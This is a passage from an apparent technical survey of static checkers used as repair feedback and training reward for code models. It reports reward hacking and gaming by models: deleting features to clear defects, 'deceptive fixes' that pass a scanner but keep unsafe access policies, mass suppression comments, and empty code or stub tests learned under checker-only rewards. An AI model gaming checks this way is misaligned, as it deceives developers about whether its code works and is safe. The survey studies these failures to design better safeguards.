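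The models do not act on every alert. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses computed at run time, though many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek left the flagged code in place in 53.4% of the cases where that rule fired. But instructing the model to put the task first is clearly not reliable enough, and Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing conflicting alerts before they reach the model. Running the scanner on a few reference solutions is one way to find such conflicts, since any rule that fires on a correct solution is a candidate for removal.

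### Repairs that delete the feature

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how often coding agents remove a defect by deleting the feature that contains it. Wynter discloses an affiliation with CodeAssure Labs, which develops CodeAssure, the commercial checker in the study. The team that built the checker also built the program that scored the repairs, although the scoring program does not use the checker. Anyone can recompute the statistics from the published outcomes, but rescoring the repairs requires records that the company shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

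The study planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a rule of the project, such as a ban on importing one layer of the software into another. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times in each set-up. Working alone, they had to review the changes and fix any problems. With CodeAssure, they received the location of each violation and a goal for the repair, but no patch. Wynter ran the experiment with and without CodeAssure's deletion check, which reports when an agent has removed a file that the pull request added.

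The table shows the percentage of the 125 runs that ended in a repair that compiled and kept the feature, followed by the number of runs in which the agent removed it.

| Model | Alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26%, 13 removed | 54%, 19 removed | 69%, 7 removed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46%, 31 removed | 70%, 29 removed | 90%, 2 removed |
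| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45%, 44 removed | 85%, 17 removed | 93%, 0 removed |

The experiment shows that a model can usually repair a violation when given the rule and the location. The gains from the findings are large, but they do not show that CodeAssure is a good checker in general. The company had configured it with each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke, while an agent working alone often had to guess them. The agents given findings also received different instructions and could take a second session.

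The deletion figures are more useful for designing a loop, because the runs with the check on and off differ in little else. Without the check, Sonnet removed the feature almost as often as it did alone. Fable deleted the feature in 17 runs in that set-up, but would have received a perfect score if only the defect's removal had been counted. With the check on, deletions nearly disappeared. However, in 21 of the 202 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file and deleted the behaviour inside it, usually a validator whose import broke a layering rule. The check missed these cases because it looks only for missing or emptied files. For Fable, the check's effect on the final repair rate was not statistically significant, partly because nine of its rewrites in one project did not compile, and the agents had no compiler to test them with.

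A model can also stop a repair too early because the checker reports no more errors. One pull request added a required argument to a function but left four calls without it, and CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of its five runs with the checker, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it repaired the defect in all five runs. Pylint found all four broken calls, and after the study the company changed CodeAssure to report them all too.

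### Deceptive fixes

*Opera* is a system in which one language model criticises the work of another, the agent. After each piece of feedback, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) track whether the agent attempted the correction and whether the original problem is gone. In one of their examples, the agent adds the safeguard that the critic suggested, but the required test still fails.

Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, looked for the same gap in repairs to Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure such as servers, networks and access rights. A scanner called Checkov compares these files with a list of security rules. Each model received one file and one finding and had one attempt at a minimal patch, so this was a single round of repair and not a loop. Alsaid and colleagues then applied five tests:

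1. Has the finding gone?
2. Does the whole file pass every Checkov rule?
3. Is the file structurally valid?
4. Can Terraform work out a plan of the changes it would make?
5. Can the evaluator compare that plan with the one from before the repair?

People then examined the repairs that reached the fifth test. They called a repair a *deceptive fix* if it removed the finding and produced a valid plan but left the unsafe condition that the rule is meant to prevent. In a typical case, an access policy used `*` to cover every resource. The model split the policy into two statements and left the `*` where, according to the paper, the scanner does not check. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone, and Alsaid and colleagues did not observe deliberate evasion.

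Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the finding in 80 of 96 repairs, but only 37 reached the fifth test. Of these, 14 came from real projects, and 10 of the 14 were deceptive (71.4%, 95% confidence interval 45.4% to 88.3%). The corresponding rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 64.3% and 57.1%.

The 71.4% probably overstates how common deceptive repairs are. None of the 23 repairs to files with artificially inserted defects was deceptive. Many real projects failed at the planning stage because the test environment lacked something they needed. After Alsaid and colleagues supplied what was missing, people examined 31 more repairs and found none deceptive. If these 31 came from the projects that had failed before, as the counts suggest, the rate for real projects is 10 in 45, or 22%.

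The ten cases are also open to doubt. Nine involve a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which the paper describes as a rule against `*` in access policies. But *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, a documentation page from Palo Alto Networks, which maintains Checkov, describes APPSEC2_AWS_11 as a rule about network traffic records. If the two numbers refer to the same rule, the paper has misdescribed the rule behind most of its evidence. The paper also states that the deceptive fixes passed all five tests, although nine of the ten introduced a new Checkov finding and so must have failed the second test. The definition of a deceptive fix is useful, but the rate needs to be replicated with more rules.

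Given those new findings, one simple safeguard would be to reject any repair that adds a finding. This rule would have caught 9 of the 10 deceptive fixes, but it would also have rejected 10 of the 23 good repairs to the files with inserted defects.

### Checking that a repair leaves behaviour unchanged

When the task is only to add types, a loop can have a much better safeguard. *AgenticTyper* checks after every edit whether the compiled JavaScript has changed, so an agent that removes a type error by deleting the code behind it gets an alert immediately. If the agent suppresses an error that reveals a real bug, it marks the place for a person to review.

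*AgenticTyper* tested the first of three planned phases on two private projects totaling 81,000 lines of code. The agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, dealt with all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for about $25, work that had taken an experienced developer a full day. The paper counts all 633 as resolved, but the agents added 409 suppression comments. If each comment hides one error, the agents silenced about 65% of them.

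The paper counts 383 of the suppression comments as necessary, because removing the error would have changed what the program does, and only 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, the agent had suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of at its source. A checker that counts remaining errors would treat all 633 alike, so a repair loop should also report how many errors it suppressed and why.

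### When a report helps

Lunghi and colleagues compared each program written with Steering with the baseline program for the same task. A case counted as *solved* if an insecure program became secure and still worked, and as *broken* if a working program stopped working. The table shows the number of cases solved, broken and in total for four of the Semgrep rules. The two larger models ran each task three times, so the cases are not independent.

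| What Semgrep flagged | Fix | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | swap in a safe library | 0 solved, 2 broken of 33 | 9 solved, 6 broken of 99 | 30 solved, 2 broken of 99 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | restructure the code | 0 solved, 6 broken of 19 | 2 solved, 23 broken of 63 | 21 solved, 0 broken of 33 |
| Command run through the system shell | restructure the code | 0 solved, 5 broken of 18 | 1 solved, 3 broken of 48 | 4 solved, 5 broken of 45 |
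| Required network address | none | 0 solved, 7 broken of 27 | 0 solved, 13 broken of 82 | 0 solved, 18 broken of 78 |

Reports helped most when the fix was local, like replacing one library with another. When the fix required restructuring the code, the two Qwen models often failed to rebuild a working program around the replacement after removing what the scanner had flagged. DeepSeek handled `eval` well but not shell commands. No model could solve the last problem, because the task required the address that the scanner flagged.

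The table undercounts broken programs. If the baseline program was already secure, Lunghi and colleagues recorded that the report "did nothing", even if the new program no longer worked. This probably explains why the last row shows only 38 broken programs, although the models removed the required address from 79 working ones. DeepSeek's 21 to 0 result on `eval` may also leave out secure programs that it broke.

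Qwen2.5-72B did little better than Qwen2.5-14B, so size alone did not make a model capable enough. Mei and colleagues also found that feedback cannot make up for a lack of ability. Their critic raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 12.4 and 15.0 percentage points on two coding benchmarks, but on a third, made up of long engineering projects, the model solved nothing with or without the critic.

Type checkers should cause less overcompliance than security scanners, because at ordinary settings they seem to reject few correct programs. Many of their reports also have a local fix, such as adding the annotations that strict mode requires. But if a JavaScript program depends on automatic conversion between strings and numbers, removing the type error can change the result. In that case, the developer has to let the model suppress the error and explain why, or the repair loop will push the model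 to break a working program.

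## Training with the checker as the only reward

The simplest reward from a checker is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, without tests or reference solutions. Any trick the model learns for satisfying the checker during training carries over to the next task, unlike in a repair loop.

### What one update does

Suppose a model writes eight versions of `median` and the checker accepts seven. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO gives each accepted program an advantage of +0.38 and the rejected one an advantage of −2.65.

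Suppose the seven accepted programs are variations on `return xs[0]` and the eighth is the correct version with the unannotated helper `middle`, which mypy rejects in strict mode. GRPO then pushes the only correct program down seven times as hard as it pushes any wrong one up. If the model writes eight accepted stubs the next time, the reward does not move it back toward the correct program.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for any reward of 0 or 1 the whole update for a prompt reduces to

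update = σ × (*s*₊ − *s*₋), with σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

Here *k* of the *G* programs earned the reward. For each program, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise that program's probability fastest. *s*₊ is the average of these directions over the accepted programs, and *s*₋ is the average over the rejected ones. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.33 for a group that splits seven to one and 0.5 for an even split, so a lone rejected program gets a large penalty, but the model usually changes less overall than it would after an even split.

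The formula does not include correctness, so the update favours correct programs only if they are more common among the accepted programs than among the rejected ones. This is the earlier condition that *r* exceeds *f*, applied to a single prompt. In the example, *r* is 0 and *f* is 1, so the condition is not met.

Many groups produce no update from the reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. In 58.8% of the 16,882 training steps, every answer in the group earned the same reward, so the only training signal was the penalty for drifting from the original model. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

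*DAPO* (2025) modifies GRPO by discarding prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and sampling more until the batch is full. With a checker as the reward, the batch then contains only tasks on which the checker accepts some answers and rejects others. False rejections can cluster on particular tasks, as they did with the TypeScript constrainer, and those tasks would then make up a larger share of the training.

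*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. Without the division, a group split seven to one gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, down from 66%. This seems preferable with a type checker, since it reduces the influence of a lone false rejection or a lone stub that happens to pass.

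The drift penalty sets a useful standard of comparison. Suppose training exactly maximised the acceptance rate minus β times the divergence from the original model π₀. The best policy would then be

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

The optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted program for a task by the same factor, and when β is small, rejected programs have almost no probability. The result is then the same as filtering, and a rare stub stays rare. Actual training does not reach this optimum, because it samples only a handful of programs at a time and each update also changes the probability of similar programs that were not sampled. But if a trained model does worse than filtering with the same checker would, it has learned something besides avoiding rejected programs.

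### A TypeScript checker as the reward

Biagiola and colleagues ran the closest direct test. They wanted the models to write programs that fit their incomplete constrainer, so they set the reward to 1 if the constrainer's incremental type checker accepted a program and 0 otherwise. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-32B until convergence, with groups of eight and a drift penalty of β = 0.04. They updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, which also limits how much training can change the model's behavior.

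Training with this reward raised the share of unconstrained programs that passed the incremental checker, across the models, from 72% to 92% on HumanEval and from 73% to 88% on MBPP. The table gives results before and after training for unconstrained generation at temperature 0.1. The last column can be calculated from the other two if every correct program compiles.

| Model and benchmark | Compiles | Passes tests | Correct among those that compile |
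|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 91.8% → 97.9% | 35.7% → 32.8% | 38.9% → 33.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 87.1% → 95.1% | 50.4% → 48.5% | 57.9% → 51.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 98.1% → 98.6% | 82.3% → 82.0% | 83.9% → 83.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 96.4% → 98.0% | 79.5% → 80.1% | 82.5% → 81.7% |

After this training, more of Gemma's programs compiled, but fewer worked correctly. Qwen's correctness hardly changed. The paper's text reports that Gemma lost 3.7 points on HumanEval, but the values in its table show a loss of 2.9. The 3.7 is probably an error, since it equals the gap between Gemma's constrained and unconstrained results before training.

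Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward, which they think favoured programs that are type-correct but do the wrong thing, like the earlier one that called `isNaN`. False rejections could explain the loss equally well. The incremental checker rejects any program that calls a function defined further down, and many correct programs do this. Training would push the model away from its usual way of laying out a solution, much as incompleteness bias does during constrained decoding, and the model may be worse at the alternatives. Running the tests on the accepted and rejected programs for each task before training would help distinguish the two explanations. The ordinary TypeScript compiler accepts calls to functions defined further down, so using it as the reward might do less damage.

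Biagiola and colleagues also took the training tasks from the benchmarks they used for evaluation. They trained each model on the tasks where fewer than a tenth of its programs had passed the incremental checker (for Gemma, 37 of the 159 in HumanEval and 90 of the 390 in MBPP), then evaluated it on the full benchmarks. Since almost every program for the training tasks had failed the checker before training, improvement on those tasks alone could account for the whole rise from 72% to 92%. It is therefore unknown whether more of the models' programs would also pass the checker on new tasks.

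The loss of correctness may be just as concentrated. If it fell entirely on Gemma's 37 training tasks, the overall drop of 2.9 points would be a drop of about 12 points on those tasks. Some of the loss could also be chance, because the ten evaluation runs repeated only the sampling, not the training, and the significance tests compare constrained with unconstrained generation, not the model before and after training.

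The training helped with its original purpose. Qwen's pass rate on HumanEval with constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, though the trained model still did better without constraints, at 82.0%.

### Empty code and added annotations

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much worse failure in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They developed REAL, a training method that rewards a program for its quality, as judged by static analysis, and for passing tests. In early experiments on a security benchmark, they rewarded quality alone, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. They describe this result in one sentence, without figures.

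They later measured a quality-only reward properly. One of their benchmarks, APPS+, consists of Python programming problems. A program earned a quality reward of 1 if mypy reported nothing, and missing annotations counted as a fault. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO, an older method related to GRPO that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of with the other rewards in a group. The table gives results on 519 test problems before and after training. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

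| Model size | Passes tests | mypy accepts | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.7% → 4.4% | 21.8% → 99.8% | 23.0% → 4.4% |
| 3 billion | 49.9% → 46.6% | 14.1% → 93.8% | 69.9% → 47.2% |
| 7 billion | 59.0% → 56.5% | 15.8% → 94.4% | 68.3% → 57.3% |

The smallest model lost more than three quarters of its correct programs, while the checker came to accept almost all the programs it wrote. Judged by the reward, it was the most successful of the three models. Correctness fell by about three points for each of the larger models, which could be chance with 519 problems.

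Annotations probably explain why training did not hurt the larger models. Before training, mypy rejected about four fifths of their correct programs, and it is hard to see what besides missing annotations could cause so many rejections of working code. A model can add annotations without changing its algorithm, and the two larger models evidently did so. The smallest model either could not or found an easier way to pass the checker, perhaps by writing the same empty programs as in the early experiments.

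The last column shows that a measurement made before training can be badly misleading. Before training, mypy accepted the 3-billion-parameter model's correct programs 2.3 times as often as its wrong ones, so keeping only the programs it accepted would have raised the share of correct programs from 50% to 70%. After training, mypy accepted 95% of the correct programs and 93% of the wrong ones. The trained model did not show the 20-point gain that the earlier measurement suggested.

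Training may not be able to capture all of that gain. The figures pool many problems, and easy problems tend to have short solutions, which are more likely to be correct and have fewer places to omit an annotation. A filter applied to the whole pool benefits from this because it discards a larger share of the programs for hard problems. Training compares a program's reward with the model's usual reward on the same problem, and within a single problem, accepted programs may be no more likely to be correct than rejected ones. Anyone planning to use the checker as a reward should therefore measure *r* and *f* among programs for the same problem.

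The reward may also have included a runtime check. REAL gives a reward of −1 to programs that fail to run, and Yao and colleagues changed nothing else in the training pipeline when they removed the tests. If the penalty still applied, it would have discouraged the models from writing code that crashes.

Training with some static rewards can make a model with 3 billion parameters write fewer correct programs. On SecCodePLT+, where a vulnerability detector supplied the quality reward, the share of its programs that passed the tests fell from 28% to 16%. The share rose from 30% to 34% for the model with 7 billion parameters.

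### A linter that beat unit tests

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on execution whenever an oracle is available. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, report a case in which a linter did better. They trained DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which are diffusion language models. Such a model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Each training run used one of five rewards:

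- Format pays 1 if the answer contains any code.
- Syntax pays 1 if Python can parse the code.
- Pylint pays the linter's score out of ten, divided by ten.
- Similarity measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution.
- Unit tests pay the share of tests that the program passes.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. LiveCodeBench is the hardest of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
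|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Unit tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| DiffuCoder | Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| DiffuCoder | Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Dream-Coder | Unit tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | Format | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Dream-Coder | Syntax | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Dream-Coder | Pylint | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
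| Dream-Coder | Similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

DiffuCoder scored 13.2 points higher on HumanEval when trained with the Pylint reward than with unit tests, and less than a point higher on the other two benchmarks. The Pylint reward also made sampling about 9% faster, because the trainer did not have to run the programs.

DiffuCoder reached 65.2% with the format reward alone, which does not measure whether the code is any good. This makes it doubtful that Pylint explains most of the gap. In DiffuCoder's training the format reward quickly approached 1, where it gives GRPO almost no training signal, so the model trained on format alone is probably close to the model before training. If it is, Pylint added about two points, and most of the gap comes from the unit-test reward making the model worse. The model's score before training would settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report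 it.

Pylint's lead over unit tests could also be due to chance. The syntax reward is only slightly stricter than the format reward, but DiffuCoder scored 52.0% with it, 13.2 points lower than with the format reward. Pylint's lead is exactly the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a single random seed, 42, for all their runs, so the results don't show how much a second run with the same reward would differ.

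The scoring rule can enlarge such differences. A task counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass. If the samples are independent, a model whose programs each have a 90% chance of passing has a 73% chance of solving the task, while one whose programs each have an 80% chance of passing has a 51% chance.

Dream-Coder also gives little support for using a linter as the only reward. When trained with Pylint, the model solved 4.0% of LiveCodeBench problems, about half as many as with the format reward. On HumanEval, it scored 1.8 points higher with Pylint than with unit tests, a difference of about three tasks.

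The results better support the narrower conclusion that unit tests make a poor reward when programs almost never pass them. The runs in the table used the hardest of three subsets of the training tasks, and the unit-test reward stayed near zero throughout. If 1% of programs pass any test, about 90% of groups of ten receive no reward, so the model learns nothing from them. With training on the easiest subset, the similarity reward overtook Pylint on HumanEval.

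Ouyang and colleagues also gave the model part of the reference solution during training. With a quarter of the tokens revealed at random, the unit-test reward reached 68.1% on HumanEval and 16.3% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above Pylint without hints. This suggests that the problem was that too few programs passed, not the tests themselves. But with half the tokens revealed, the HumanEval score dropped back to 54.5%, so these results also seem to vary a lot from run to run.

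Even strong results with Pylint would be weak evidence about type checkers, because Pylint is not sound, more than half of its rules concern style or best practice, and its score is graded. A graded score is useful because the programs in a group rarely all earn the same reward. But under ordinary GRPO, small differences count as much as large ones. If seven programs score 9 and one scores 8 because it lacks a docstring, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if the eighth had failed completely. Ouyang and colleagues say they did not rescale rewards globally, which may mean their trainer left out the division by the standard deviation that causes this.

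### Rewarding unit tests for their form

Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, used a static reward to train OpenAI's Codex to write unit tests for C# methods from 82 open-source projects. Their method, RLSQM, analyses the syntax of each test without running it. A test scores −1 if it has a syntax error, 0 if its syntax is correct, and 1 if it also has a desired property, such as containing an assertion or calling the method under test. A second model learns to predict this score, and its predictions serve as the reward.

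Training directly from the base model, Codex, was unstable and led to repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests. Steenhoek and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on generated tests that called the method under test, contained an assertion, and had no duplicate assertions, conditional logic or exception handling. They also compared saved checkpoints on held-out projects and chose the one with the best overall quality. They call this selection critical because the model could otherwise end up generating empty tests such as `TestFocalMethod() {}`, or improve only on the rewarded property.

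With these precautions, the best version wrote tests with correct syntax 99.6% of the time. Compared with the base model, training raised the share of tests with an assertion by up to 23 percentage points and the share that called the right method by up to 18. A test that calls the right method, ignores the result and asserts that true is true would count toward both shares. Steenhoek and colleagues did not measure whether the tests compile, pass or find bugs, so the experiment shows that a static reward can teach a model the form of a good test, but not that the tests became more useful.

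An update can reinforce more than the property that earns the reward. In one of their results, training the model to call the method under test produced more assertions than training it to write assertions did. In their data, 34% of these calls appear inside an assertion, so the reward model had probably learned to score both highly. Shortcuts can spread in the same way. Rewarding one stub that passes the checker is likely to make other stubs more probable, including stubs for other tasks.

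### Why some runs collapse and others hold

Model strength has the clearest effect on correctness. On every benchmark in the two studies that compared sizes, the largest model's correctness held up best, although the smallest model did not always lose the most. Stronger models were probably better able to satisfy the checker while still solving the problem. They did not simply have less to learn, because on APPS+ mypy initially accepted the two larger models' code less often than the smallest model's.

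The GRPO arithmetic suggests why this matters. A stub that is the only accepted program in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, but if six real attempts also pass, the stub and each of those attempts get +0.38. Training therefore reinforces the stub less when the model can also write well-typed solutions, even though both receive the same reward.

When almost no program passes its tests, a unit-test reward provides little signal, and a checker can look good by comparison, as Pylint did on the hardest subset. This is when a trainer is most tempted to rely on the checker alone. It is also when doing so is riskiest, because stubs may face little competition from working programs. Easier tasks or hints during training may be a better response, since both make passing programs more common.

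The effect of training length is harder to judge. Ouyang and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data with a low learning rate, which leaves little time for a shortcut to become common in the model's output. Biagiola and colleagues trained until convergence, but with a small adapter and a drift penalty. Steenhoek and colleagues had to choose among checkpoints, which suggests that more training can make a model worse. None of these studies measures functional correctness at successive checkpoints under a checker-only reward, so it is unclear how early correctness starts to fall.

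Stopping once the acceptance rate levels off still makes sense, because by then most groups produce no update and the few programs still rejected may be good ones. After Yao and colleagues' training, mypy rejected 32 of the 3-billion-parameter model's 519 programs, and 12 of those 32 were correct. It rejected 29 of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs, and 12 of those were correct.

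## Combining the checker with tests and other signals in training

A trainer who can run the model's programs can use tests as well as the checker. Tests measure whether a program does the task, and the checker can find faults on paths that no test reaches. GRPO needs a single number for each program, so the trainer has to decide how to combine the two results.

### Four ways to combine two results

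Let *c* be 1 if the checker accepts a program and 0 if it rejects it, and let *t* be the share of tests that the program passes. A trainer can combine them in several ways:

- A weighted sum pays α*c* + (1 − α)*t*, where α is the checker's weight.
- A gate pays (1 − α)*t* and adds α*c* only if the program passes every test.
- A penalty pays *t* and deducts a fixed amount if the checker rejects the program.
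- Screening pays *t* but leaves rejected programs out of the update, which then pushes the model neither toward them nor away from them.

The table shows each method applied to four versions of `median`, with ten tests, α = 0.5 and a penalty of 1. The stub is `return 0.0`, and none of the tests has 0 as its answer.

| Version of `median` | Sum | Gate | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub, accepted, passes no test | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
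| Real attempt, one type error, passes 6 tests | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | left out |
| Correct, rejected for a missing annotation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | left out |
| Correct and accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the rewards are added, the stub earns more than an incomplete attempt that does most of the task, and as much as a correct program that lacks an annotation. In a group of one stub and seven of these incomplete attempts, GRPO gives the stub an advantage of +2.65 and each attempt −0.38.

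Reducing the checker's weight, α, helps in some cases. The attempt earns more than the stub once α is below 0.375, because (1 − α) × 0.6 is then larger than α. With ten tests, any α below 1/11 makes passing one more test worth more than being accepted by the checker. But if no program in a group passes any test, the rewards differ only by the checker's result. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so one accepted stub alongside seven rejected attempts gets an advantage of +2.65 whether α is 0.5 or 0.01.

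Deducting 1 for a rejection ranks the four versions in the same order as the sum, because the result is *t* + *c* − 1, which is twice the equal-weight sum minus 1. GRPO cancels the doubling and the subtraction, so the two rewards produce identical advantages. A penalty is a separate method only if it targets something narrower than rejection, such as an ignore comment.

The gate reverses the ranking of the stub and the attempts. In the same group of eight, the stub now gets −2.65 and each attempt gets +0.38.

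A gate gives the checker almost no influence when few programs pass the tests. Suppose a program earns 0 if it fails any test, 0.5 if it passes them all but the checker rejects it, and 1 if the checker accepts it too. If only one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 whether or not the checker accepts it, because the other seven earn 0. The checker affects the update only if at least two programs pass and it accepts one and rejects another. When each program has a 50% chance of passing, 96% of groups contain at least two that pass. At 10% the share is 19%, and at 1% it is 0.3%. A gate therefore removes nearly all of the checker's influence on hard tasks, where the tests also give the least guidance. But those tasks also produce the fewest correct programs to compete with stubs, so losing the checker's signal there is probably worth it.

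### REAL's mixed reward

REAL, the method whose quality-only version taught the smallest model to write accepted but wrong programs, normally uses a weighted sum:

*r* = α × *r*(quality) + (1 − α) × *r*(function)

On APPS+, mypy again supplies the quality reward, and the function reward is the share of tests passed. Yao and colleagues say they average the two, which implies α = 0.5. They report no results for other weights, but they compare the mixed reward with each reward alone. The table leaves out the quality-only runs.

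| Model size | Reward | Passes tests | mypy accepts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 billion | tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion | mixed | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion | before training | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 billion | tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| 3 billion | mixed | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
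| 7 billion | tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion | mixed | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

For the two larger models, adding mypy to the reward barely reduced correctness and led most of their programs to pass the checker. The smallest model passed the tests on 29 more of the 519 problems with the mixed reward than with tests alone. That gap is large enough to be interesting but could still be chance, since a second training run might differ by as much.

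This result looks surprisingly good, given that a stub earns 0.5 just for passing the type checker. One explanation is that the most common checker error on APPS+ is a missing annotation, which is easy to fix. Once a model annotates its programs, a real attempt earns the same 0.5 plus something for every test it passes, so it scores higher than the stub. Adding the two rewards is riskier when programs are hard to type correctly, because real attempts then keep missing the checker's half of the reward.

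REAL's reward of −1 for programs that fail to run discourages careless code but also makes stubs attractive. If a real attempt either is correct and accepted, earning 1, or crashes, earning −1, it must succeed more than 75% of the time to beat the stub's 0.5 on average. A model could also avoid the −1 by catching the exception and returning a default, and mypy would not report an error. The published results do not show how often the models did this.

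Mypy supplied both the quality reward and the quality score in the results. A program that silences mypy with a cast or an ignore comment would therefore count as high quality in both. The test results are more trustworthy because they come from problems outside the training set.

After mixed training, mypy is no longer useful for filtering out wrong programs. It accepts 93% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct programs and 91% of its wrong ones. For the smallest model, the figures are 95% and 96%. A developer who trains a model on a checker's output is unlikely to gain much by filtering with the same checker afterwards.

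The strongest argument for a second signal comes from SafeSQL, a set of database tasks. Yao and colleagues ran a detector on the programs to look for SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. Before training, the detector found no vulnerability in 88.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs. After training on tests alone, that fell to 5.9%, although the share passing the tests rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Programs that paste the user's input into the command can pass ordinary tests, so the reward did not discourage them. With a reward that combined the tests with the detector, the detector found no vulnerability in any of the 85 programs, and 85.9% passed the tests, one program fewer than with tests alone.

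Adding the security signal lowered the test pass rate more on SecCodePLT+. The smallest model passed the tests 58.5% of the time when trained with the mixed reward, compared with 73.2% when trained with tests alone. The larger models' pass rates fell by two or three percentage points.

In one example from training on SafeSQL, the smallest model learned to satisfy the checker before it got the logic right. Its first query was vulnerable and required both conditions when the task asked for either. It then learned to pass the input safely, but corrected the condition only later. The quality reward generally levelled off before the test reward, so a trainer who watches only the total reward may see it rise for some time before the programs do more of the task.

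### Earlier mixtures

Before REAL, researchers often had no tests for their training tasks and paired the compiler with a reference solution instead. The first of these systems aimed mainly at getting programs to compile. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented CompCoder in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*. CompCoder fine-tunes a model, applies reinforcement learning with compiler feedback, and then trains the model to distinguish programs that compile from those that don't. It raised the average compile rate over CodeGPT, an earlier model, from 44.18% to 89.18% in code completion and from 70.3% to 96.2% in generating code from a description.

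PPOCoder shows that a large rise in compile rate can mean little. Its reward, described in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023), adds a compiler signal to two measures of similarity to a reference solution, then subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. One measure compares the programs' syntax trees, and the other compares which variables take their values from which. In one experiment, the model had to fill in the last 25 tokens of a Python function. The compile rate rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, but the share of completions that exactly matched the original code stayed at 42.6%.

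The original functions all compiled, so exact matches did too. They made up 82% of the compilable completions before training and 44% afterwards. A completion can be right without matching the original, so these figures may understate any gain in correctness. The completions stayed as similar to the originals as before, which supports Shojaee and colleagues' argument that the model did not simply learn to write trivial code, but is weak evidence that the additional compilable completions work.

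Where tests were available, PPOCoder used them instead of only checking that the program compiled. A program received +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. On this scale, a stub that fails every test scores higher than a real attempt that crashes. The likeness scores, each between 0 and 1, could also outweigh the tests. For example, a near-copy of the reference with one wrong comparison might score 0.9 on both measures and receive −0.3 + 1.8 = 1.5. A correct program that uses a different algorithm and scores 0.2 on both would receive 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. On APPS, the benchmark from which APPS+ later came, PPOCoder raised the share of problems that a 770-million-parameter model solved on the first attempt from 1.30% to 1.74%.

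Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, used a gate instead of a sum. Their method, RLCF, works as follows:

1. The model writes a whole program, and the compiler analyses it.
2. If there is an error, the trainer cuts the program off at the place the compiler reports and gives the remaining part a reward of −1.
3. If the program compiles, a second language model compares it with a reference solution, without knowing which is which. The more the generated program looks like the real solution, the higher its reward.

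Cutting the program at the error penalizes the faulty code more precisely than giving the whole program a single score. If a Java program calls `append` on an object that has no such method, the mistake is either that call or something before it, such as the object's type. The code after the call may be fine, and the −1 does not apply to it.

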